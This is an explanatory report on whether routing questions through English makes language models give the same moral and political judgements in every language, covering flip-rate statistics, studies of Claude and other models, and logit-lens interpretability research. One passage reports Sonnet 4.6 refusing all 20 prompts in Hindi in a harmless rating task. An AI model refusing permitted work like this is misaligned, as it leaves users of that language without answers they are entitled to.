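# Routing language models through English to get the same values in every language

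## What is an English pivot, and what counts as behaving the same in every language?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People question the same model in dozens of languages, and the advice or moral judgement they get can depend on the language they use. An English pivot is any method that processes a non-English request through English before returning the answer. The reasoning is that the answers should be alike if every question passes through one language.

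*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes the kind of disagreement that a pivot would have to remove. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. The model's verdict went against the parents when the story was in English and favoured them when it was in Chinese translation. In another case, a couple asks relatives who are staying with them to stop showering together. The English verdict was that this was an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress, while the Chinese verdict was that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in a Chinese family. The researchers chose their detailed cases because the verdicts flipped, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

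Neither user would notice the difference, and as Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, people cannot protest against a difference they cannot see, or switch to another product because of it. *Claude's values across models and languages*, a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a less dramatic example in which a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each ask Claude to assess the same business plan, and one may end up thinking better of it than the other.

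### What happens between question and answer

A model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A sequence of layers then revises those numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers between layers are not themselves in any language, although they can be closer to one language than to another.

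Developers train the layers in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of examples and feedback to teach it to follow instructions, decline some requests and answer in a certain manner. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem before giving the final answer.

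English dominates both stages. It had by far the largest share of a 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pre-training. Spanish had 4.47%, Indonesian 1.01% and Persian 0.88%, according to *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026). The shortage is worse for reasoning traces. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) found that existing public collections of long traces in other languages held a few hundred to a few thousand examples per language, so they machine-translated about 500,000 English examples into each of five languages. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better where data is abundant, but says it does not yet know which properties of its data cause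 the differences.

### Three routes through English

Suppose the paternity-test question arrives in Chinese.

In pre-translation, a separate system translates the Chinese text into English, the model answers the English text, and the answer is translated back into Chinese. The company that runs the service decides whether to do this, though a user can do the same by hand with a translation app. The company can store and check the English text, but the user normally sees only the Chinese. Because the model never receives the Chinese wording, pre-translation can ensure at most that the same English text gets the same answer, and a translator may not produce the same English text from every language. *Separating form and meaning* (2023) suggested a variant without the separate translator, in which the model is instructed to translate the prompt into English itself and then do the task, to improve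 performance in languages with less data.

In English reasoning, the model reads a Chinese question without translating it, writes its reasoning trace in English and gives its verdict in Chinese. Lasbordes and colleagues call this English-pivoted reasoning, in contrast to native reasoning, where the trace stays in the user's language. They describe the English pivot as the default in current open reasoning models. The developer sets that default through post-training. When Lasbordes and colleagues trained versions of one model on French or Swahili traces, each version then reasoned in that language without further instruction.

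A model's deployer can also request a reasoning language in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but the request may fail. Li and colleagues told models that they were native Chinese speakers who think exclusively in Chinese, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, still could not produce Chinese reasoning. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) reports the same problem in agents, models that carry out a task in steps by calling tools. Even when the input was in Hindi script, about 99% of the characters in the agents' reasoning belonged to the basic character set used for English. The agents also called a translation tool more than any other tool on five of the six test sets. When the researchers told the agents to stop going through English, the agents complied less than 1% of the time.

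Some services show the user the English trace, while others show a summary or nothing. Seeing the trace is of little help to a user who doesn't read English. The trace is also just more output, not a record of the model's computation, and Li and colleagues claim to control only the language of that output.

The latent pivot is a by-product of training, so nobody has to decide to use it. The question, reasoning trace and answer may all be in Chinese while the states in the model's middle layers resemble those for English words. Neither the user nor the company running the service has a setting that turns this off, and it isn't visible in the text on the screen. Researchers look for it with tools such as the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate states as if they were about to be output as words. This requires access to the model's internals.

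These routes can combine. A model may reason in English about a dilemma written in Chinese while its middle layers also represent text in a form closer to English, and a company may translate the dilemma into English beforehand. Evidence that one route makes answers more alike across languages does not show that another does.

### What sameness means

Language invariance means giving substantively the same answer to a question in whatever language it is asked. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) considers whether a model could be a polyglot, with one set of answers that it can express in any language, or a multitude, which behaves like several monolingual models with different values. The paper tested both ideas on European survey questions that human translators had prepared in eight languages, and neither fitted. The same models gave the same answer in nearly every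 language to some questions, but gave language-specific answers to others. Invariance therefore has to be established question by question, since a single score for a model hides this variation.

A model can be equally accurate in two languages without giving the same answers. Resck and colleagues imagine one that scores 60% in both but fails on entirely different questions in each. A model can also give the same answers in every language and be "simply consistently wrong", in the phrase of *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages. *Separating form and meaning* argues that an identical wrong answer in two languages is better evidence of common internal representations than an identical right one, because a model could have learned the right answer separately from each language's texts.

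On factual questions, accuracy and consistency are also hard to measure separately. A perfectly accurate model is consistent, so a method that only improves accuracy will raise consistency too. To separate the effects, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) compares pairs of answers within the same state of correctness (both right, one right, both wrong). The paternity-test dilemma has no answer key, so researchers can measure whether a model gives the same verdict in different languages, but agreement cannot show that the verdict is good.

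Consistency across languages is also different from fit with local values. A model that gives a user from Mexico the typical United States answer in every language is perfectly consistent, but its answers don't reflect where the user is from. Resck and colleagues give this example and measure the two properties separately for that reason. Whether a model should give the same answer in every language depends on the question.

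Fluency is also separate from agreement, since an answer in faultless Chinese may reach a different verdict from the English one and a clumsy answer may reach the same verdict. The term "language consistency" can be confusing here, because *LinguaMap* (2026) uses it for the share of replies that come back in the language the user asked for, regardless of whether their content agrees.

### Average shifts and individual flips

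Studies of language invariance commonly report one of two numbers. The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes when only the language condition changes. The difference in averages compares how often the model condemns, agrees or refuses in each language overall. Suppose a model judges the same 100 dilemmas in English and in Chinese:

| | Condemned in Chinese | Excused in Chinese | English total |
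|---|---|---|---|
| Condemned in English | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Excused in English | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Chinese total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model condemns 40% in both languages, so the difference in averages is zero, but 12 of the 100 people asking would have received the opposite verdict in the other language. If *a* is the share of items that flip towards condemnation and *b* the share that flip towards excuse, the flip rate is *a* + *b* and the difference in averages is *a* − *b*. The averages can therefore be equal however many items flip, as long as the same number flip in each direction.

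Real models come close to this. Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 847 dilemmas from an English-language internet forum. It condemned the person asking in 42.7% of cases when both the story and the reasoning were in English, and in 44.8% when both were in Chinese. These rates differ by only about two points, but 15.6% of individual verdicts flipped, which implies that roughly 9% became harsher in Chinese and 7% more lenient.

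An average can also appear to improve when the underlying behavior has not. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how strongly ten small open models preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, in English and in seven other languages. On individual items, the preferences were generally about as strong in the other languages as in English, but they were often different preferences, and they cancelled out in the average. As a result, the average stereotype score was lower than in English in all 70 combinations of model and language, which an auditor could easily mistake for less bias. Kumar could not tell whether the models had different associations in those languages or translation had changed what the sentences expressed.

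Some statistical tests also miss flips that cancel each other out. McNemar's test, a standard tool for paired yes-or-no answers, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other, so it would detect no difference in the table above. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used it alongside a direct count of agreement. The study put 48 Swiss referendum questions to leading models in Switzerland's four official languages, using the government's own texts, and found consistency across languages of between 50% and 98%, depending on the model. Agreement across four languages is a stricter standard than agreement between two, so these figures do not convert directly into a two-language flip rate.

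A low flip rate can also mislead, because a model that always picks the first option never flips. Resck and colleagues therefore use a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It also treats each invalid reply as different from every other reply, so garbled output cannot count as agreement. In the table, observed agreement is 88%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same 40% condemnation rate would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The corrected score is (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

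### The noise floor

Some of the 12 flips in the table might have occurred without any change of language. A researcher can check by rewording the English dilemmas without changing their meaning and asking them again in English. Suppose 5 of the 100 verdicts change. That 5% is the noise floor, the disagreement found when the same question is repeated or reworded within one language. The change of language might then explain the remaining 7 percentage points.

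Subtraction gives only an approximate language effect. If rewording and language flip verdicts independently, a few dilemmas flip twice and return to their original verdict, so the language effect is about 7.8% rather than 7%. That independence is doubtful, because any change may flip the verdict on a finely balanced dilemma. The number of dilemmas matters more than either correction. With 100 dilemmas, treating the two counts as independent, the 95% interval around the 7-point excess runs from about −1 to 15 points, so there might be no language effect. With 1,000 dilemmas and the same percentages, it runs from about 5 to 9 points.

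The choice between repeating and rewording also changes the floor. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, a repeated question mostly gets the same answer. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the sequences of steps that agents took on identical tasks. At temperature zero, agreement averaged 0.84 between two runs in the same language and 0.61 between languages. At a moderate temperature, same-language agreement fell to 0.70, while cross-language agreement hardly changed. The apparent language gap halved only because the agents became less consistent within each language.

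However, repeating the same prompt alone sets too low a baseline for disagreement. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested models that grade texts and found that, on all four tasks, rewording the prompt reduced agreement more than rerunning it did. Some unknown part of the 15.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 may therefore be sensitivity to phrasing, because Li and colleagues ran each condition once at temperature zero and did not reword the English stories.

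That part can be large. In Kumar's audit, rewording the English changed 26–35% of the models' preferences and translation changed 37–46%, while unrelated choices would have differed on 47–50% of items. These were small models choosing between near-identical sentences, and a large model's judgment of a full dilemma may well be steadier. But reporting a 40% flip rate without the rewording rate would have greatly overstated the effect of language.

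A translated question differs from its original in wording as well as language, so the translation also needs checking. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models a 62-item political questionnaire four times in each of English, Spanish and French, then repeated the test with paraphrases and independent translations. The models' answers still differed between languages, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, changed with the wording.

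## How much do models' values change with the language of the question?

Models differ widely in how much their values change with the language of the question. In the Swiss referendum test by Barmettler, GPT-5.4 was the most consistent across languages (98%) and Mistral Large the least (50%). Consistency scores also depend on which languages are tested. Romansh, one of the four in that test, has only about 60,000 regular speakers, so a model that reads it poorly could score low even if its German, French and Italian answers all agreed.

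### Claude in everyday conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study based on real conversations rather than test questions. The researchers sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which the user had set a subjective task, with about 5,000 for each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of the site's 20 most common languages. The sample covers two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news article *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

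Claude itself marked whether each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, was present in the reply in each conversation. The researchers then condensed the list into four axes, based on which values tend to appear together. For instance, a reply with more encouragement than accuracy lies towards the warm end of the warmth-to-rigour axis.

| Axis | Languages at one end | Languages at the other |
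|---|---|---|
| Deference (giving people what they want) to caution (guarding against harm) | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Warmth to rigour | Warmth: Hindi, Arabic | Rigour: English, Russian |
| Depth to brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candour (about errors and uncertainty) to execution (a polished, confident result) | Candour: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

Replies in different languages differed most on the axis from warmth to rigour. Those in Hindi and Arabic stood out for humour, polite language and praise for people's ideas, while those in English and Russian stood out for challenging assumptions and asking for evidence.

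People who write in Hindi may ask for different things from people who write in Russian. If they asked for comfort more often, Claude's replies in Hindi would be warmer even if the language itself had no effect. The researchers therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. This is weaker than asking the same question in two languages, because the controls remove only the differences between users that the labels for task, topic and values capture.

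The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values, which The Decoder specifies as the variation left after these controls. The 15% measures how well four numbers summarise 339 labels, and the share of variation due to language could be much smaller. Language could also affect values that the axes leave out.

Comparing models helps show what shifts on these axes mean in practice. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were 0.38 standard deviations apart on the axis from deference to caution. If replies follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 reply would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 reply about 61% of the time. Researchers can detect a shift of that size across thousands of conversations, but a user would have trouble noticing it in one.

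The labels may also be biased. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them. Some of what counted as warmth in Hindi and Arabic was polite language, and if Sonnet 4.6 mistook ordinary polite forms for personal warmth, it would have exaggerated the difference. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. The labels also don't show whether the warmer replies gave different advice.

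### Opinion surveys

In February 2026, Labat and colleagues compared the effect of language with that of trivial changes in formatting. They used 24 questions from the European Values Study, an international survey of public opinion, each with five possible answers. They asked each question in 5,760 versions, combining eight languages, all 120 orders of the answers, two kinds of answer label and three ways of ending the prompt. They began with more than thirty open models and kept those that gave their most common answer in over 40% of versions, twice the rate expected from random choice. Only seven passed, all of them Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or Mistral Nemo models from 2024.

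Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the seven models, still gave its most common answer in only 59% of versions on average, or 77% if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as the same answer. To find out how much of this variation was due to language, the researchers measured the uncertainty in each model's answers in bits. A model that always gives the same answer has 0 bits of uncertainty, and one that splits evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and staying neutral has about 1.58. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.84 bits, and knowing the language of the question removed 0.19 bits, a little over a fifth. For Qwen 2.5 72B, knowing the language removed nearly a third of the uncertainty.

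Knowing the order of the answers removed about as much uncertainty as knowing the language. But there were 120 orders and only eight languages, so order was more likely to match the variation by chance. Once the researchers adjusted for this, language was more informative than order in all seven models.

The averages hide large differences between topics. All seven models, in all eight languages, rejected giving men priority over women for jobs, and they agreed almost as uniformly that gay couples make equally good parents. Their answers split on work and family duty. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, mostly agreed in two languages that work should come before leisure, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. The same models would therefore look like polyglots, in the terms Labat and colleagues use, on a test about discrimination and like multitudes on a test about family obligations.

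### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass questionnaire scores respondents from −10 to 10 on an economic scale, from left to right, and a social scale, from libertarian to authoritarian. In October 2026, Levy Yeyati and colleagues reported scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. All five models scored on the economic left in every language, and 14 of the 15 model-language combinations were also on the libertarian side.

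Switching from English to French moved some models a long way within that region, but not in any consistent political direction. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 went from −5.7 to −0.9, while GPT-5.2 went the other way, from −5.7 to −7.4. Qwen 2.5 hardly moved.

A bad translation could produce shifts like these. The researchers identified 13 robust shifts, meaning ones that did not depend on a handful of questions, and then replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with fresh machine translations of the English one. Twelve of the 13 shifts kept their direction and remained robust, so errors in the official translations probably don't explain most of them.

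However, this check kept the same English questionnaire, so if its wording pushed a model to the left, both comparisons would be affected. The results were less stable when the researchers also reworded the questionnaire in all three languages. GPT-3.5 had been 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but that difference disappeared. Four of the five models were now clearly further left in Spanish than in English; before, only Mistral Large had been. Four models' English economic scores rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points, although part of the rise may come from running the two versions in separate sessions. GPT-3.5's large shifts in French appeared in every check, but the direction of a one- or two-point shift is probably not very reliable.

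Not every study finds a substantial effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues (2026), who found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. This may be partly because Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 screened models that gave robust answers.

Studies also disagree on whether language changes how models compare with one another. On the Political Compass, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, but some of those models were almost tied to begin with. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in English and Russian on the same scenarios, each a choice between two defensible actions. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same even though their scores changed.

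*OptimismBench* (2026), which measures bias in models' forecasts, found much larger differences between models than between languages. Across 17 models and six languages, the typical spread was 7.2 percentage points between models in one language, compared with 1.5 points between languages in one model. Claude models were among the most stable. However, forecasts are not moral judgements, and these averages can hide individual answers that flip between languages.

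Some newer models also answer questions about sex and religion differently depending on the language. In a small test in March 2026, two sizes of GPT-5.4 and the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 4.6 rated topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. Arabic prompts generally produced lower ratings for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher ones for religion. Ratings for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less. Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer all 20 times it was prompted in Hindi. Translation may have changed the meaning of the prompts, so the test is better evidence that differences persist than of how large they are.

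### Moral verdicts and the reasons given for them

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A 2026 revision covers 13 open models, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. On dilemmas translated from English, the models' verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish on 18% of items, from those in Russian on 20% and from those in Chinese on 21%. These rates are a little above the 15.6% that Li and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4 when both the story and the reasoning changed language. Farid and colleagues did not measure the noise floor either.

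In one dilemma, a person who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model had to decide whether this was a reasonable explanation. It answered yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but no in Arabic, where it said that the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her. The model also suggested in Russian that the trainer might be inefficient, but still found the explanation reasonable. In Hindi the model produced no verdict that the researchers' software could read.

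For a second test, Farid and colleagues used UniMoral, a set of dilemmas with judgements collected from people in each of the six languages. They scored each model against the majority judgement in the language concerned:

| Language | Average score of the 13 models |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The score is a weighted F1, which equals 1 when every verdict matches. Because the judgements are local, neither translation nor a bias towards American or British opinion can explain the gap. But the scores measure how well verdicts match local judgements, not how well they agree across languages, and the dilemmas in some languages may have been harder or more disputed.

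The Hindi figure is weak evidence that the models hold different values in Hindi. If two answers are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5, and a model that always picks the same answer scores about 0.33. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less in Hindi. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, did about as well in Hindi as in English. Qwen 3.5 27B scored 0.90 in both English and Arabic but 0.34 in Hindi. On translated questions, its Hindi score was 0.93 for justice and 0.13 for duties. These swings suggest that many models misread the Hindi instructions or kept giving the same answer.

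Models' reasons varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B classify Qwen 3.5 27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences for overall welfare, was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was more common. The explanations also followed similar steps, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle.

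If so, two users can receive opposite verdicts backed by the same kind of argument. But the evidence that explanations converge across languages is limited. It comes from one model's explanations, and an expert checked only 40 of the classifications, all in English or Hindi. Many of the prompts also told the model which ethical theory to apply. This instruction was the same in every language, so it probably made the explanations more alike.

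### What causes the differences, and what a pivot could change

The training data are one likely source of these differences. Anthropic points out that languages differ in the kind of text available as well as the amount, so professional writing, for instance, may be overrepresented in some. To look for direct traces of the data's influence, Farid and colleagues matched phrases in answers from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to its training documents. Among matched documents with a web address, the share in the same language as the answer was about 97% for English, 85% for Spanish, 89% for Chinese and above 89% for the other three languages. A shared phrase doesn't prove that a document influenced a verdict, but the answer to a question in Russian plausibly draws mainly on what the model learned from Russian text. Pre-translation could address this, since the model would then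 draw on what it learned from English for every question.

Weaker comprehension probably explains much of the gap in Hindi and Arabic, and it may matter in Sinhala too. *LKValues* (2026) tested models on Sri Lankan social values and found that switching between English and Sinhala changed accuracy more than switching between a prompt specific to Sri Lanka and a universal one. Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. In tests by Farid and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 improved greatly in Arabic and Hindi as it grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, but the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in both languages than some smaller ones. Pre-translation would help where the translator understands the language better than the model does. Reasoning in English would help less, because the model still has to read the question in its original language.

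Post-training may also have less effect outside English. Labat and colleagues note that models' answers agreed across languages on subjects that developers' harm guidelines tend to cover, such as discrimination and the environment, and diverged on work and family, which those guidelines cover less. One possible explanation is that post-training makes answers uniform only where developers have applied it. Another is that the training texts agree on the same subjects. Weeber and colleagues found that political training in English alone shifted answers almost equally in five Western European languages, so routing through English may add little for languages closely related to it. If post-training carries over less well to Hindi or Arabic, either pre-translation or English reasoning could give users of those languages more of its effect.

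The last possible explanation is that a model has learned cultural associations, such as that Arabic texts are on average more religious or that Hindi speakers expect a more polite reply, and answers accordingly. Routing through English could suppress these associations, but that would be an improvement only if they were unwanted. Anthropic says it does not yet know how much of the variation in Claude's values is desirable.

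The current variation may not reflect local values well. Farid and colleagues compared the models' UniMoral decisions with the moral values of the people who had judged the same dilemmas. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of those values significantly predicted the models' decisions. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the comparison could have missed a modest link.

Models would still be sensitive to wording whichever language they were routed through. A translator has to choose among several English phrasings, and for GPT-3.5 a change of phrasing alone erased a two-point difference between Spanish and English.

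## Do models already process other languages through English?

If a model's middle layers already convert a Chinese question into something close to English, its answers differ across languages despite that conversion, and translating the question first may change less than expected. Most of the evidence for this conversion comes from the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

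### How the logit lens works

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. It has the same length in every layer: 4,096 numbers in the smallest version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a prediction in three steps:

1. It normalises the hidden state, which rescales the numbers to a standard overall size.
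2. It multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. This gives every token a score, which is higher the more closely the hidden state points in the direction of that token's row.
3. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The logit lens applies the same three steps to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as though the model ended there. If *h*ₗ is the hidden state at layer *l* and *U* is the unembedding matrix, the probabilities are

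*p*ₗ = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*ₗ))

Softmax gives each token a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score, so a token that scores two points higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. Their prompt, which contained no English, listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave the French word "fleur" and left its translation blank. In the last layer, the most likely next token was 花, the correct Chinese translation, but in the middle layers it was the English word "flower".

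### The detour through English in Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues used three tasks: translating a word, repeating a word, and supplying a missing word from a description of it. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so that they could take the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly from the lens. They also tested smaller sets of German, French and Russian words. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese 0.13%.

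In the largest version, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Most likely token under the lens | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None stands out | The model is combining tokens into words and larger units of meaning |
| 41–70 | The correct word in English | The model is working with concepts |
| 71–80 | The correct word in Chinese | The model is turning the concept into a word of the output language |

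The two smaller versions followed the same pattern, and so did the missing-word task. But when Llama 2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rose alongside that of the English one or even faster. In the other languages, English still came first. The vocabulary may explain this difference. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian, and the detour through English seemed weaker where a language had its own tokens.

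The researchers interpret Llama 2's middle layers as operating in an abstract "concept space", in which the concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model has seen so much more English. English would then influence how the model represents meaning, without the model having to translate the prompt into English, work out the answer and translate it back. The researchers also measured how closely the hidden states line up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, on a scale where a typical token's own row scores 100%. The middle layers scored only about 20%, so much of their content had no bearing on which word the lens displayed.

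### What the lens can miss

The lens can only show items in the vocabulary. A hidden state that represents a concept in no particular language still appears as the nearest word, and any part of the state that does not point towards a token is not shown. Most languages are also harder to detect than English because more of their words take several tokens.

The lens's results for early layers are not very informative, because it decodes them with a matrix that the model learned to use only after the last layer. In the first half of Llama 2's layers, the uncertainty in the lens's output was about 14 bits out of a possible 15, which is close to treating all 32,000 tokens as equally likely. Those layers may still contain plenty of information about the question in a form that the lens can't decode. A variant called the tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's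 final prediction. In the flower example that prediction is Chinese, so the correction would tend to turn "flower" into 花 and hide the effect that Wendler and colleagues were looking for.

A word that researchers can read from a model's hidden state may also have no effect on the answer. To find out, they have to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

### Content words, function words and steering

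In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) combined the lens with such interventions and went further than Wendler and colleagues, concluding that models make their key decisions in a space centred on English. They had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, then applied the lens to the models' layers to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23 35B. Aya-23 is designed for 23 languages and Gemma 2 mainly for English, so the range fits the idea that English matters less in more multilingual models.

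The English equivalents appeared mainly for words that carry a sentence's content. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for water, lake and sun first appeared in English, while the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not. Some of this contrast may come from the method, since "du" has no one-word English equivalent. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) instead measured the combined probability of English grammatical words of any kind. When the model translated from English to Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, this probability rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. However, some of those words could be left over from the English source.

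For the interventions, Schut and colleagues used steering vectors. To steer a model towards love, for example, they would subtract its hidden state for "hate" from its hidden state for "love" and add a multiple of the difference to the hidden state while the model writes:

*h*ₗ ← *h*ₗ + γ(*h*ₗ(love) − *h*ₗ(hate))

Here γ sets the strength. Schut and colleagues built vectors for various topics in all five languages and counted an attempt as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Vectors built from English generally worked better than those built from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. They argue that if the space were universal, the language of the vector should make little difference.

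Another possible explanation is that a model that has seen far more English has a cleaner representation of an English word, and a cleaner vector would steer better even in a neutral space. The advantage is not consistent across studies. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used the difference between "good" and "bad" to make Llama 3 continue Spanish and Chinese texts more positively or negatively. English vectors worked about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones, with little loss of fluency. Both studies show that a change derived from English words can affect what a model writes in another language, so the model makes some use of the middle-layer states that the lens decodes.

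### Models that learned from less English

If English has a special role only because it dominates the training text, a model trained mostly on another language should process text through that language instead. Wu and colleagues tested this with sentences from the English and Chinese Wikipedias. In the Llama models, the middle layers were closest to English even when the text was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, they were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, whose training mixture is fairly balanced, had no clear latent language, and the tokens nearest to its middle layers were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

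In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found a more gradual change in Japanese. They compared Llama 2 with Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and with LLM-jp, whose training text was half English and half Japanese. Many Japanese words take several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities of successive tokens to score whole words. On Japanese tasks, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured English, those of Swallow showed both languages, and those of LLM-jp showed mostly Japanese. In LLM-jp, Japanese was stronger than English when the answer was in Chinese, but weaker when the answer was in French. Shared characters can't easily explain this, because the researchers chose words that are written differently in Chinese and Japanese.

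Aya-23 falls somewhere between processing other languages through English and a truly multilingual process. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama 3.1 8B on 54 translation tasks. The two models differed significantly in how strongly eight of 13 languages were active in their intermediate layers. When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in its later middle layers, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the most active, so Trinley and colleagues consider their hypothesis of a truly multilingual process only partly supported.

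Translation from English is a weak test of the latent pivot, though, because English may appear in the middle layers only because it is the source language. A better test keeps English out of both the source and the target. Wendler and colleagues used this design, and *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) includes it among its tests. Baichuan-2's results on English text are also stronger evidence, because neither the input nor the expected continuation was Chinese.

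### A working language or a shared space?

These results could mean that the model translates everything into English and then does the task in English. They could also mean that the middle layers use a shared representation of meaning that isn't specific to any language, and that the lens displays it as English because English words happen to be nearest to it.

Wu and colleagues favour a version of the second. Their semantic hub hypothesis, named after a neuroscience theory of how the brain combines information from different senses, has two parts. Inputs with the same meaning should have similar hidden states in the middle layers, and the model's dominant language should "anchor" this shared space, so that the hidden states can be interpreted in that language through the lens. The first part held in a test on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Translations had more similar hidden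 states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers, even in BLOOM. BLOOM therefore has a shared space without a recognisable latent language, which is hard to explain if sharing depends on translating everything into English.

The same effect appears with inputs other than natural language. When Llama 2 processed a list of numbers in code, its middle layers favoured the word "and" after a comma, as if continuing an English sentence. When LLaVA, which accepts images, processed patches of plain colour, the token nearest to its internal representation was often the colour's English name. It seems more natural to describe this as a common space with English labels than as translation into English.

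Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the shared space by activation patching, or copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. In one experiment, Llama 2 was translating the word for "lemon" from French to Chinese, and they replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with one from a run translating "book" from German to Italian. Copying from an early layer didn't change the output. Copying from layers 12 to 16 made the model produce "lemon" in Italian, and copying from later layers made it produce "book" in Italian. The model had determined the output language before the concept, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

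In a further experiment, the researchers averaged the hidden states for one concept across five source languages, none of them English, and copied the average into the French-to-Chinese run. This made the model more likely to produce the correct Chinese word. If the model had a separate version of "book" for each language, the average should have been incoherent. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. The result also held in larger and newer models, including Aya-23 and the Chinese-developed Qwen 1.5.

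This is good evidence against separate concepts for each language, at least for simple nouns, but it does not rule out that the model works in English. If the model had converted each of the five words into the English "book", the average would have worked just as well.

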